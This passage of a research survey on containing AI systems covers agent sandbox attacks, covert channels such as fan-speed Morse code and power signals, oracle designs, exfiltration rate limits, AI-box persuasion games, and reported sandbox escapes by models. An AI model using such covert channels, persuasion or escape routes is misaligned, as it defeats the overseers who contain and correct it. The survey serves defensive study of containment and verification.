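An operating system enforces security without relying on its users to behave well. It gives each program separate memory and requires users to go through the kernel to read protected files. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need the same arrangement. In their comparison, the model is an untrusted user, its tools are system calls, and the software that runs the agent is the kernel.

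The researchers tested four open-source agents that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw is the best known, NemoClaw is a protective wrapper around it, and the other two are alternatives to it. The researchers prepared 16 attacks, in which an outsider either sent the agent messages or supplied a malicious add-on. They ran each agent in a virtual machine, restored it to the same starting state before every attack, and monitored its actions from the kernel instead of relying on its own reports. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

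| Agent | Approach | Successful attacks | Successful attacks on the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
| IronClaw | Redesigned for security | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | Very little code, optional sandbox on | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 |

(The totals leave out attacks that did not apply to a particular agent.)

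Sandboxing stopped most of the attacks it was meant to stop but did much less against the others. All four agents revealed one user's secrets to another and sent messages to people they had no reason to contact. Secrets leak between users because agents don't have anything like separate memory for each program, so information from different users and tools can end up in the same text that the model reads. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool only the information it needs, but none of the four agents did so.

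The choice of model mattered more for some agents than for others. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5 without adapting the attacks, only 5 of the 16 worked on OpenClaw, but 6 still worked on IronClaw. The more careful model therefore hid many of OpenClaw's weaknesses without removing them, and an attacker who rewrote the messages might have found them again. These attacks all came from outsiders, so they show how well each agent's software enforces its limits on a tricked model. A misaligned model might find other ways around those limits.

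### Checking each action twice

A sandbox can stop an agent from reaching a file, but not from misusing a file that it is allowed to read. ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, published in August, proposes checking each action before and after it happens. His example is an agent that screens job applications:

1. The agent proposes a plan for evaluating a candidate.
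2. A separate verifier checks the plan and the inputs against a written contract, which lists the information the agent may use and the results it may produce.
3. The agent carries out the plan.
4. The verifier checks the result and compares the plan with a log of what the agent actually did.

If anything doesn't match, the system passes the case to a person. The verifiers that check structure and procedure are conventional programs, not language models, so an instruction hidden in a candidate's CV cannot make them ignore the contract. Each verifier handles a single contract, identified by a digital fingerprint, so an attacker cannot quietly substitute another. The system clears the agent's working memory after each candidate so that one application cannot influence the next.

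The contract is the weak point. It can forbid the agent to use a candidate's sex, but a conventional program may not detect that the agent is using a hobby or a choice of school as a substitute. ElBendary leaves such questions of meaning to other safeguards, which may include language models. A contract can also fail to mention something harmful. The architecture is only a design so far; ElBendary works through the job-application example on paper and leaves building and attacking a prototype to future work.

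Several of his arguments also assume that the agent cannot alter the logs. *Airlock* describes a prototype designed to provide such logs. It runs the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, which the processor keeps apart. All the agent's file and network requests go through the supervisor, which checks and records them. On 12 ordinary tasks, each repeated six times, this raised the average time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Storing the records in a separate protected ledger added another 4%.

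The processors that *Airlock* needs were not yet available, so its designers measured its speed on a development board that approximates them. They also tested whether the prototype worked, but did not have an agent try to break it. They acknowledge that an agent working with a compromised host computer could still pass information through the timing of its requests or its use of shared hardware.

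## Limiting what passes in and out

An AI system is useful only if it sends something out, so even an otherwise perfectly secure container needs an opening. Developers have to decide what the system may send out, how much, and who may see it. They face a similar choice about what goes in.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were working on how to stop programs from leaking data long before anyone had a dangerous AI to contain. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A tax program, for instance, needs to know the customer's income, and its owner may have written it to pass that figure on. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He noted that customers can detect a program that does its job badly from its wrong results, but usually see no sign that their data has leaked.

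He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

| Kind of channel | What it is | One of Lampson's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anything the program can write and an outsider can read | A temporary file that the owner reads before the program deletes it |
| Legitimate | An output that the program needs for its job | The bill, since its exact amount can encode data |
| Covert | A route that was never meant to carry information | The program's effect on the speed of the computer |

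Covert channels are the hardest to close. A program that switches between heavy calculation and reading from the disk changes the speed of everything else on the machine, and another program can measure the changes. The signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable codes will get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero, though it may take a long time. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan to send Morse code. Babcock and colleagues suggest that a system could also send a signal by shaping the graph of its power consumption.

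Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He thought this impractical because almost every program needs the operating system, so he allowed calls to programs that the customer trusts or that are themselves confined. For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer, not the program, determines what goes into them. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the owner can only accept or refuse the job. The operating system makes the program run at a speed the customer has chosen, slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads if necessary.

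According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little effect on performance, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Lampson's less demanding alternative was to tolerate some leakage and limit its rate.

Masking also works only for channels that someone has identified. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. He was considering a program whose author had planned the leak in advance. A capable AI system could look for new channels while running, and it might try to send out more than a customer's data, such as instructions to an accomplice, a copy of itself, or an argument for releasing it.

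### Oracles

The philosopher David Chalmers considered an ideal he called the leakproof singularity, in which developers create advanced AI inside a simulated world that nothing can leave. He concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI system has to affect people in some way to be useful or even interesting to them. Even observing the system lets information out of the simulation. Chalmers still thought simulated worlds were worth using in the early stages of advanced AI, when a system might not yet be clever enough to exploit what its observers see.

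If something must come out, developers can restrict its form, for example by building an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in their 2012 paper "Thinking Inside the Box" that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AI systems, which makes sense because an unrestricted system could do everything an oracle can and more. But the paper warns that people could still fall into traps, give in to manipulation or come to depend on the oracle. If a government always followed an oracle's advice, the oracle would in effect be acting through the government.

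A chatbot without tools is roughly an oracle. AI companies had many of these by 2023, then turned them into agents because customers wanted AI to do tasks as well as describe how to do them. Any proposal to keep powerful AI as an oracle has to overcome the same commercial pressure.

An oracle may also have a motive to manipulate. Suppose developers reward one for accurate forecasts of a company's share price. If it predicts bankruptcy and investors believe it, they may sell their shares and make the forecast come true. The oracle would then get a high score for a prediction that did great damage. *Oracle paper*, a post in which Armstrong introduces his later work, frames this like a cryptography problem in which Alice wants answers from her oracle without letting it pass key information to an eavesdropper called Eve.

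One of his solutions is the counterfactual oracle. Before each answer, a random process decides whether anyone will get to read it. For the share price, the reward could be

- −(forecast − actual price)² if nobody reads the answer;
- 0 if somebody does.

Suppose software hides one answer in 100, waits for the actual price, and then scores the forecast. People read and use the other 99 forecasts, but the oracle's reward for those is zero whatever they do, so it gains nothing by influencing them. Because the oracle can't detect in advance which answers will be hidden, its best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer.

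This is ingenious, but it suits only questions that software can mark later without anyone seeing the answer, such as what a share will cost in June, rather than how to cure a disease. The forecast may also be wrong once people act on it, because it predicts what would happen if they never saw it. The largest assumption is that training produces a system that pursues exactly this reward, one question at a time. To be sure of that, developers would first have to solve much of the alignment problem.

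*Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (Häggström, 2018) examines a stricter limit proposed by Toby Ord. The oracle can answer only yes or no, and its operators reset it after every answer. This resembles Lampson's requirement that a confined program have no memory between calls. After a reset, the oracle can't remember a plan, but it might work out the same one again. If each fresh copy could tell from its question roughly how many others had come before, it might guess what the earlier copies had said and add the next part of a message.

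### Questions that are safe to ask

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) addressed Chalmers's problem by proposing a protocol that might delay harm from superintelligence while people benefited from it. He would allow only "safe questions", which a person could answer without the AI's help. Each possible answer should seem equally likely beforehand, and a panel of experts would check that each question qualified.

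His example is a scientist with two potential cures for cancer. Testing either would take three years, and the scientist thinks each is equally likely to work. The AI may say only which to test first. If exactly one of them works, a scientist who tosses a coin will have a cure after three years or six, so the average wait is

(3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5 years.

An honest AI would reduce this to three years and a hostile one would raise it to six. At worst, the AI could therefore waste a year and a half compared with the coin. The protocol's best feature is that it limits the damage from a bad answer, as well as the amount of information, without anyone having to trust the AI.

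The limit works only if the scientist has understood the choice correctly. If one of the cures had a delayed side effect that trials would miss, a hostile AI could choose that one. Questions that are safe individually may also be unsafe as a series. Twenty yes-or-no answers select one of about a million possible research programmes, and no panel could examine them all.

People would also be tempted to relax the rules. A scientist who heard "test the second one" would want to know why, and an explanation in ordinary language would let much more information out. Yampolskiy hoped only that the protocol would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

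### Counting the bits

The amount of information in a set of answers is easy to calculate. If an oracle answers n questions and has k possible answers to each, there are kⁿ possible sets of answers, and they can carry at most

n × log₂ k bits.

Twenty questions with four possible answers therefore release at most

20 × log₂ 4 = 20 × 2 = 40 bits.

Computers normally store an English letter in eight bits, so 40 bits can hold five letters. A page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits, 600 times as much. Good compression might shrink the page to about 3,000 bits, still 75 times the limit. Babcock and colleagues describe such a tight limit as the strictest possible policy, since a few bits leave no room for hidden messages or tricks. They would also securely shuffle the answers before anyone saw them, to give the system less control over what readers received.

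The calculation covers only the official channel. If the oracle can also choose when to answer, and somebody can tell which second of a minute the answer arrived in, the timing adds log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, to each question. Over 20 questions this adds 118 bits, raising the total to 158, almost four times the intended limit. Lampson's masking would solve this. A simple program outside the container could hold every answer and release it exactly one minute after the question.

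Limits on the rate of data are also useful at a much larger scale. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes.

If only one gigabyte a day can leave the building, copying out the whole model takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. By then the model would be badly out of date, and the developer would have had many chances to notice the copying. The limit works against both human thieves and a model that tries to copy itself. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025 to help protect its model weights.

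The 2,000-day figure is a best case for the developer. Storing each parameter in half a byte makes the model somewhat less accurate but reduces the time to 500 days. Ten separate connections that each allowed a gigabyte a day would reduce it to 50, so the limit has to apply to all of them together. The limit is also awkward for a company that serves the public, because ordinary answers to a million customers, at 1,000 words each a day, come to about six gigabytes. The company would have to exempt this traffic and check it in some other way, or keep the weights on machines that don't send data to customers directly.

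A limit that protects the weights does almost nothing to protect smaller secrets. One gigabyte holds more than 300,000 pages of text, so a password, a description of a new training method or a plan for a weapon would get through on the first day. The 40-bit limit, which allows about five letters, would stop most of these, but it would also rule out nearly everything people now use AI for, including writing programs and reports.

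### When one bit is enough

Even a very tight limit may not prevent serious harm, because harm does not depend on the number of bits leaked. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) revisits Lampson's case but replaces the service and its owner with AI agents that can reason about each other. Unlike the program in Lampson's case, a strategic agent has a reason to choose the most damaging bits to leak through the bill. If both agents know that the most valuable fact about a customer is whether they will default on a loan, the bill only has to carry a yes or a no, and the agents need no prior agreement about what that signal refers to.

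Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on leakage supports a claim about harm only if at least one of the following is also true:

- the sender is not strategic;
- the two sides lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact;
- the channel can carry less information than the most harmful fact contains.

The last of these is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose that one patient in 100 has a certain diagnosis. The average information in learning whether a particular patient has it is

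−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

A single yes-or-no signal can carry a full bit, about 12 times as much. But an ordinary limit works well if the harmful information is spread over a long document, because leaking 40 bits of a 100-page design is unlikely to help anybody build it.

The argument is theoretical, and it applies only if a recipient understands the signal and acts on it. A single oracle whose answers go only to careful developers may have no such recipient. Two copies of the same model are more worrying, because they have learned the same things and would probably find the same facts important. AISI's agents have already left messages for one another in public.

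Schroeder de Witt also doubts that better monitoring will solve the problem as AI improves. More capable monitors can detect more, but more capable agents can disguise their signals better and choose more harmful things to send, and he thinks the agents gain more. That is a plausible guess, but he offers no measurements. The safer conclusion is that developers should consider what the worst possible message would do, not only how long it could be.

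### People as a channel

The people who read a system's answers are also part of the channel, because an AI that cannot break out may be able to persuade someone to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a well-known game to test this in 2002, after repeatedly hearing from people who were sure that nothing an AI said could make them let it out. He offered to play the AI, with the other person as gatekeeper. They would talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and he would pay the gatekeeper $10 if he was still in the box at the end.

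The rules he later published favour the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper may reject every argument, behave illogically or drop out of character, but must keep talking until time is up. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" doesn't count, because the release has to be voluntary. Neither player may reveal what they said without the other's consent.

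Yudkowsky won the first game in March 2002 and the second, for $20, in July. People then offered him thousands of dollars to play. He played three of these games, won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him. The gatekeeper who lost the first of these three games had set out not to care about the money, and thought afterwards that Yudkowsky couldn't have beaten anyone with a strong reason outside the game to win. That gatekeeper still supports boxing AI.

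Others have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes winning as the AI, after an earlier loss, under stricter rules that barred the gatekeeper from chatting with other people or answering "k" to everything. The losing gatekeeper later said that letting the AI out had not been the right decision, and described it as more like going through a phase. Tuxedage then lost two games for money, one of which lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Tuxedage thought the AI rarely won, but *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another AI win.

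Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. There were only a handful of games, the players were volunteers with an unusual interest in AI, and the secrecy prevents anyone from checking what persuaded them. The gatekeepers also knew that no real AI would escape, so they had little to lose by giving in. Yudkowsky's record got worse as the stakes rose, which suggests that having little to lose made gatekeepers more likely to give in.

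Other features of the game make the gatekeeper's job easier than it would be with a real system. The AI player was only human and had only a few hours. The player was allowed to lie, but tricking the gatekeeper into an accidental release did not count as a win. A real system could escape that way. It might also talk to many people and need only one of them to give in. The games show that someone who is confident of resisting can still lose, but they don't show how often a trained employee would fail.

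Experiments with actual AI models are better evidence, although they measure something different. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their beliefs with a version of GPT-4. The participants' confidence in the theories fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In a 2025 study, also in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models persuaded nearly 77,000 people on political questions. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness tended to make the models' statements less accurate.

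So models can change what many people think by talking to them, and developers can make them better at it. Changing an opinion is very different from getting an employee to break a rule they have promised to keep. The experiments also used models that are now old, and their participants had no instructions to resist and no training, colleagues or legal duty to help them do so. A laboratory therefore can't tell from these results how much to trust its gatekeepers.

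A laboratory can avoid relying on any one person's resistance. The people who talk to the system don't need to have the power to release it, and a release could require several signatures. Yudkowsky suggested testing a version of the game in which the AI would have to convince all or most of a committee of gatekeepers. A committee should help most if its members don't all talk to the system, since a single good argument might otherwise convince everyone.

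Babcock and colleagues also propose deciding who may see each kind of output. They consider publishing an output much riskier than showing it to developers. Some outputs are safer than others, such as those optimised in training for a known purpose other than persuasion. A list of predicted protein shapes gives an AI less opportunity to persuade readers than an essay does.

Text can also affect the computer that displays it. Some programs treat certain sequences of characters as commands, and flaws in such programs have allowed text to run code. An image file can also run code if the software that opens it has a flaw. Developers should therefore convert outputs into a very simple format before anyone opens them. Babcock and colleagues suggest adding random noise to images to destroy hidden messages, though this somewhat reduces image quality.

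### Keeping information from the system

A system can't leak a secret it never had, so withholding secrets is the most reliable answer to Schroeder de Witt's problem. The same approach applies to information that would help a system escape. Chalmers argued that a leakproof box would have to stop information from leaking in as well as out, because a superintelligent system that had read human texts could model its observers' psychology and work out how to be released.

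Security engineers usually distrust secrecy about how a defence works, because attackers tend to find out. Babcock and colleagues think secrecy is more reasonable for AI containment, since researchers control everything the contained system learns from. That was a fair description of a laboratory experiment in 2017, but it is less true of an agent that can search the web and may find documentation for its own sandbox.

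Developers can withhold information from an AI system to varying degrees. The easiest method is to filter sensitive material out of the training data, though a researcher might still include some by accident as part of a larger collection. Developers can also stop the system from accumulating information about them between runs. A stricter approach is to let the system interact only with a simulated world that contains as few clues as possible about the real one. DeepMind's Atari-playing system arguably worked like this, since its only input was old video games.

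The strictest version would put all of the system's computations inside a simulated world and prove that even a complete description of that world revealed nothing important about ours. Babcock and colleagues doubted that anyone could prove this. Researchers disagree about how much a very intelligent system could infer from a little data. Yudkowsky has speculated that a tiny amount would reveal much of how the world works, while Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, has argued that learning requires a lot of gradual observation. A system that could run experiments might also discover facts that nobody had told it.

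Secrecy also hinders value learning. A system that knows an operator would do anything for a sick child knows something important about what that person values, but it also knows what to offer in exchange for its release. Babcock and colleagues hoped researchers might find a subset of information about human preferences that was enough to develop value learning but not to enable manipulation. They did not identify one, and they expected that value learning would make secrecy less effective and that developers would need other defences against manipulation.

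Developers of today's language models have largely settled this conflict in favour of learning, because much of the models' usefulness comes from what they have read about people's wants and fears. Developers can still withhold particular facts, such as the names of the staff on duty and the passwords for nearby machines.

Withholding facts about the container also has a drawback, because a model cannot choose to respect a boundary without information about where it is. Claude attacked real organisations in 2026 partly because its instructions wrongly described the test as a simulation. A reasonable compromise is to tell the system clearly what it may not do, but withhold details of how the container would stop it.

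### Running a model under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. In a toy version, you encrypt each number by multiplying it by a secret key, say 1,009, so 3 and 4 become 3,027 and 4,036. A computer that doesn't have the key can add these to get 7,063 without decrypting either number or the sum. Whoever holds the key can then divide 7,063 by 1,009 to get 7.

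The toy version would be easy to break. Real schemes hide the numbers much better, and they allow multiplication as well as addition. Those two operations are enough to build any calculation, including a language model's. Developers could therefore run a whole model in encrypted form and keep the key on another machine, so that no one could read the intermediate steps on the computer running the model.

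This could close many covert channels at once. The computer carries out the same operations in the same order whatever the encrypted values are, so its speed, power consumption and radio signals reveal nothing about what the model is computing. This would avoid the weakness of Lampson's approach, which required developers to think of each channel separately. The model would also be unable to read anything on the machine around it, which would make a flaw there very hard to exploit.

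Running a model on encrypted data is very slow. In 2024, Jungho Moon and colleagues ran BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, on encrypted text. A single pass took a little over ten minutes on one GPU, about 100,000 times longer than the few milliseconds it takes without encryption. At that rate, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take more than 11 days. Frontier models are also thousands of times larger than BERT-base, and they need a separate pass for each word or part of a word they write. Better algorithms and specialised chips may make the method much faster, but it would have to speed up by several orders of magnitude before a company could use it for ordinary work.

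Even with encryption, somebody has to decrypt the final answer, which could still contain a manipulative argument or a harmful instruction. An agent would need every action decrypted before other software could carry it out, which would give it thousands of such openings. Developers also could not see what the model was doing unless they decrypted its intermediate steps, and any monitor that could read those steps would become another possible way out.

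## Testing a container and proving things about it

Every barrier described so far, from a Docker container to an encrypted model, may have a flaw that its builders missed. Developers can look for flaws by attacking the container, or try to prove that certain flaws don't exist. Attackers test the real container but can try only the attacks they think of. A proof can cover everything the AI might do, but it applies to a mathematical description of the container, which may not match the real one.

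### Attacking the container

Schneier's Law applies to containers too, so a developer should have outsiders attack one before putting a dangerous AI system inside. Singh and colleagues warn that such a test can be too easy if, for instance, the attackers try only outdated techniques or faults that are convenient to simulate. The attack team needs at least the skills and access that the AI has in the threat model.

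AI models can now do some of this work. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that leading models tested on SandboxEscapeBench often broke out of containers that had a common setup mistake, though none solved the hardest tasks.

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a later test. Dinaburg, who works for the security company Trail of Bits, asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from the kind of virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox. It escaped, and did so again after he installed all the available updates. He then rebuilt the virtual machine software from its newest source code, and the model escaped a third time through previously unknown flaws. A check for known flaws would have passed that last version. One person's tests on one machine can't show how often such escapes would succeed, but a single success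 is enough to show that this machine would not hold this model.

Testers should also break parts of the container on purpose to see whether the rest responds. Singh and colleagues give the example of a robot's stop command, which may arrive too late if it has to wait in a blocked queue behind other instructions. Testers should send the command while the queue is blocked, record how long the robot takes to stop, and check that restarting it doesn't quietly restore its access. They should test a monitor both for missing real violations and for interrupting harmless work.

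Planted faults also give a rough idea of how many real ones remain. Suppose testers plant 20 faults in a copy of the container, and an attack team finds 15 of them along with six real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the team finds about 75% of whatever is there. The container then had about

6 / 0.75 = 8

real flaws, and two are left. This is probably an underestimate, because testers can plant only the kinds of fault they already know about.

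### Records from the run itself

A container's settings may change after it passes its tests. Singh and colleagues therefore require a record that each control was active during the run in question. A configuration file is not enough because it shows only the intended settings. A small program could provide a better record by trying a forbidden connection at the start of every run and logging whether it is refused. This check would probably have exposed the setup mistake that left Claude online during Anthropic's tests.

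Testers also need to keep the records of failed and discarded runs. If they keep only the successes, the container will look safer than it is, even if every log is genuine.

Singh and colleagues' rule about the weakest necessary evidence also limits what a developer can claim from the records. Suppose an agent does well on copies of real websites, using imitation accounts, and the testers keep complete records. This may be strong evidence that the agent can do those tasks in that sandbox. But if nobody has tested whether the permission checks would restrain the agent on real accounts, the developer can't claim that it would use those accounts safely.

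Even a long series of clean runs is limited evidence that a container is secure. To be 95% confident that a container fails in less than a fraction p of runs, a developer needs about 3/p independent runs without a failure, because a container that failed at that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through that many. Showing a lower rate than that of Anthropic's incidents, about one in 23,500 runs, would therefore take roughly 70,000 clean runs. That result would apply only to runs like those in the test, and would provide little evidence about whether the container could hold a more capable model or one that was trying to escape.

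### Safety cases

Developers need a way to combine all this evidence into a decision. Many industries use a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the method formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

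Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. Their version has six steps. For a laboratory that wants to run 50 copies of a research agent on an isolated network, the steps might go like this:

1. Describe the whole system and the decision, which is to run the 50 agents for a month without internet access.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as "an agent reaches an outside computer" or "the model's weights leave the building".
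3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for instance that no outsider can steal the weights.
4. Divide the system into parts that are small enough to analyse, such as one agent and its sandbox.
5. Argue that each part is unlikely to cause any of the unacceptable outcomes alone.
6. Argue that the parts are unlikely to cause one together, for instance by passing messages through shared storage.

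The developer may also assign a probability to each outcome. The chance that at least one outcome occurs is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so two outcomes at 0.04% and 0.05% together stay within a limit of 0.1%. But the individual probabilities are often judgements, and a figure like 0.04% can look much more precise than the evidence behind it.

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is a baby, or because he is in jail, which corresponds to containment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists what a developer has to claim in a containment argument. The claims are that restrictions stop the system from using its ability to do serious harm, that nobody will modify it so that it can use that ability, and that nobody will steal its weights. The claim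 about theft matters because a thief could run the model without the container.

### Why isolation scores well now and badly later

Clymer and colleagues rated 16 arguments for safety on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could provide at best, and whether they would still work for very capable AI. Two of the ratings are especially relevant here:

| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
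|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is isolated | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| A formal proof shows that the AI model behaves safely | Weak | Strong | Strong |

In an argument from isolation, a developer argues that the system can affect the world only through a few intended channels and cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through them. A leading AI company could put such an argument together within a year without any fundamental research, and the strongest version could be enough on its own to justify running the system.

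The scalability score is low mainly because isolation limits how useful an AI can be. To score "moderate", an argument has to work for AI that can do at least half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, in one of the world's ten largest economies. Most of that work involves dealing with the outside world, which an isolated system can't do. Even if the isolation held, companies would have to loosen it to get the work they wanted. Isolation may last longer for tasks that need little outside contact, such as proving theorems. Clymer and colleagues give the rating as weak in one place and moderate in another, but their reasoning fits the lower one.

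They also worry about any argument that relies on restricting an AI system, because the developer has to show that its attack team is about as good as the AI at finding ways out. The team has some advantages, since it knows how the defences work, can try again after each failure and can use AI to help. But a system with superhuman abilities might plan escapes that no human team would think of. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues could point out that GPT-4 seemed far from able to copy its own weights out of a company. Developers of the models that came two years later have a much smaller safety margin.

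People writing a safety case are also tempted to look for evidence that the system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would concentrate on what could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both a safety case and a risk case. The developer would argue that the system was safe, independent experts would argue that it was dangerous, and a regulator would decide after hearing both sides.

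### A theorem about predicting harm

Some researchers have asked whether a computer could do the judging instead. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that this is impossible in general, and that total containment is therefore impossible too. (Their theorem first appeared in a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016).)

The argument rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. To see why, suppose such a procedure exists. You could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to predict whether that program would finish when given its own text. If the prediction is that it would finish, the second program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops. When the second program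 is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The prediction is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure works for every program, so the procedure can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether program R will harm people when given the input D.
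2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
4. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if T finishes on I, and causes none if T runs forever.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T finishes on I.
6. This would work for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

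(Nobody has to run HaltHarm for this to work. It only has to be a program that somebody could ask about.)

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program and can take at least one harmful action. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. No procedure can always tell whether the machine would do harm, so they conclude that it is not containable.

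The mathematics is correct, but it has little to do with superintelligence. An ordinary office computer can also run any program, given enough memory, and some programs could delete a hospital's records. No procedure can decide, for every program the computer could run, whether that program will delete them. People still use office computers and protect the records in other ways.

### What the theorem leaves possible

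The proof is about a single procedure that must be right about every program. Even Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can contain powerful AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". We can still show that a particular program will always finish, such as one that prints a single word and stops. The theorem leaves open whether someone could prove a particular AI system harmless.

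A checker can also reject every program it can't prove harmless. It will then never approve a harmful program, but it will reject some harmless ones. The theorem allows this, because it rules out only a checker that makes no mistakes of either kind. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions exist, but say that they will always have some error rate, however small. All of those errors could be rejections of harmless programs. But a checker this cautious might reject almost every AI system worth using.

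One way to limit the loss from refusing programs is to check their text instead of their behaviour. Rice's theorem, a more general result, extends the problem to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses it to argue against proofs of alignment, but notes that the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's description. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever open a network connection, but a simple search can find out whether a program contains an instruction for opening one. A developer who accepts only programs without that instruction will reject some that would never have used it, which is usually a small loss.

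In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose avoiding the problem by building AI systems only from operations already proved to be aligned. They accept that nobody can check every finished system, but say that infinitely many systems are still safe by construction. However, today's language models get their behaviour from training, and nobody knows how to build an equally capable one from proven parts.

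Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to stop after a finite number of steps. This removes the halting problem, because anyone can find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Developers already set time limits for agents. But an agent can do a lot of harm within the limit, and somebody still has to define harm precisely enough for a computer to recognise it.

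Finally, developers can restrict a program's effects without predicting what it will do. A computer with no network hardware can't open an internet connection, whatever program it runs, so the theorem is no obstacle to preventing that effect. This approach doesn't help with effects the developer has to allow, such as showing an answer to a person who may act on it.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject formal verification (checking software by mathematical proof) as a way to contain superintelligence. They say it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty has to take in the state of the world. This is a good objection to proofs about the AI, but a much weaker one to proofs about the container, which people can keep small and design with a proof in mind.

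### Proving the container without trusting the AI

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) do this for the software that turns a model's outputs into actions. They compare their method to a nuclear reactor whose control rods fall under gravity when the power fails. They want a container that works whatever is wrong with the AI, just as the rods work whatever went wrong with the rest of the reactor.

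The proof assumes only that the AI chooses from a fixed list of action types. It represents the model as an empty procedure that may return any action on the list at any time, and the container has to follow its rules whichever action the procedure returns. The proof therefore covers every sequence of actions, including any that a clever, hostile model might choose.

A step limit is a simple example. Let k be the number of steps an agent has taken and K the most it may take. At the start, k is 0, so k ≤ K. If the agent asks for another step while k is less than K, the container allows it, and k rises by one to at most K. If k equals K, the container refuses and k stays the same. So k can never exceed K, and the proof doesn't depend on the agent's goals or intelligence.

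The general version writes a safety rule as

Π(s, a, e, s′),

where s is the state of the container before an action, a is the action, e is what happens at the boundary as a result, and s′ is the state afterwards. The proof has two parts. First, Moon and Varshney show that a simplified model of the container obeys the rule for every possible sequence of actions. Then they show that each step of a more detailed model corresponds to a permitted step of the simplified one. It follows, one step at a time, that the detailed model always obeys the rule as well. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checked all of this.

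They applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. They proved that an agent could read files only inside its own workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Claude models wrote most of the specifications and proofs, and Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program.

### What the proof does not cover

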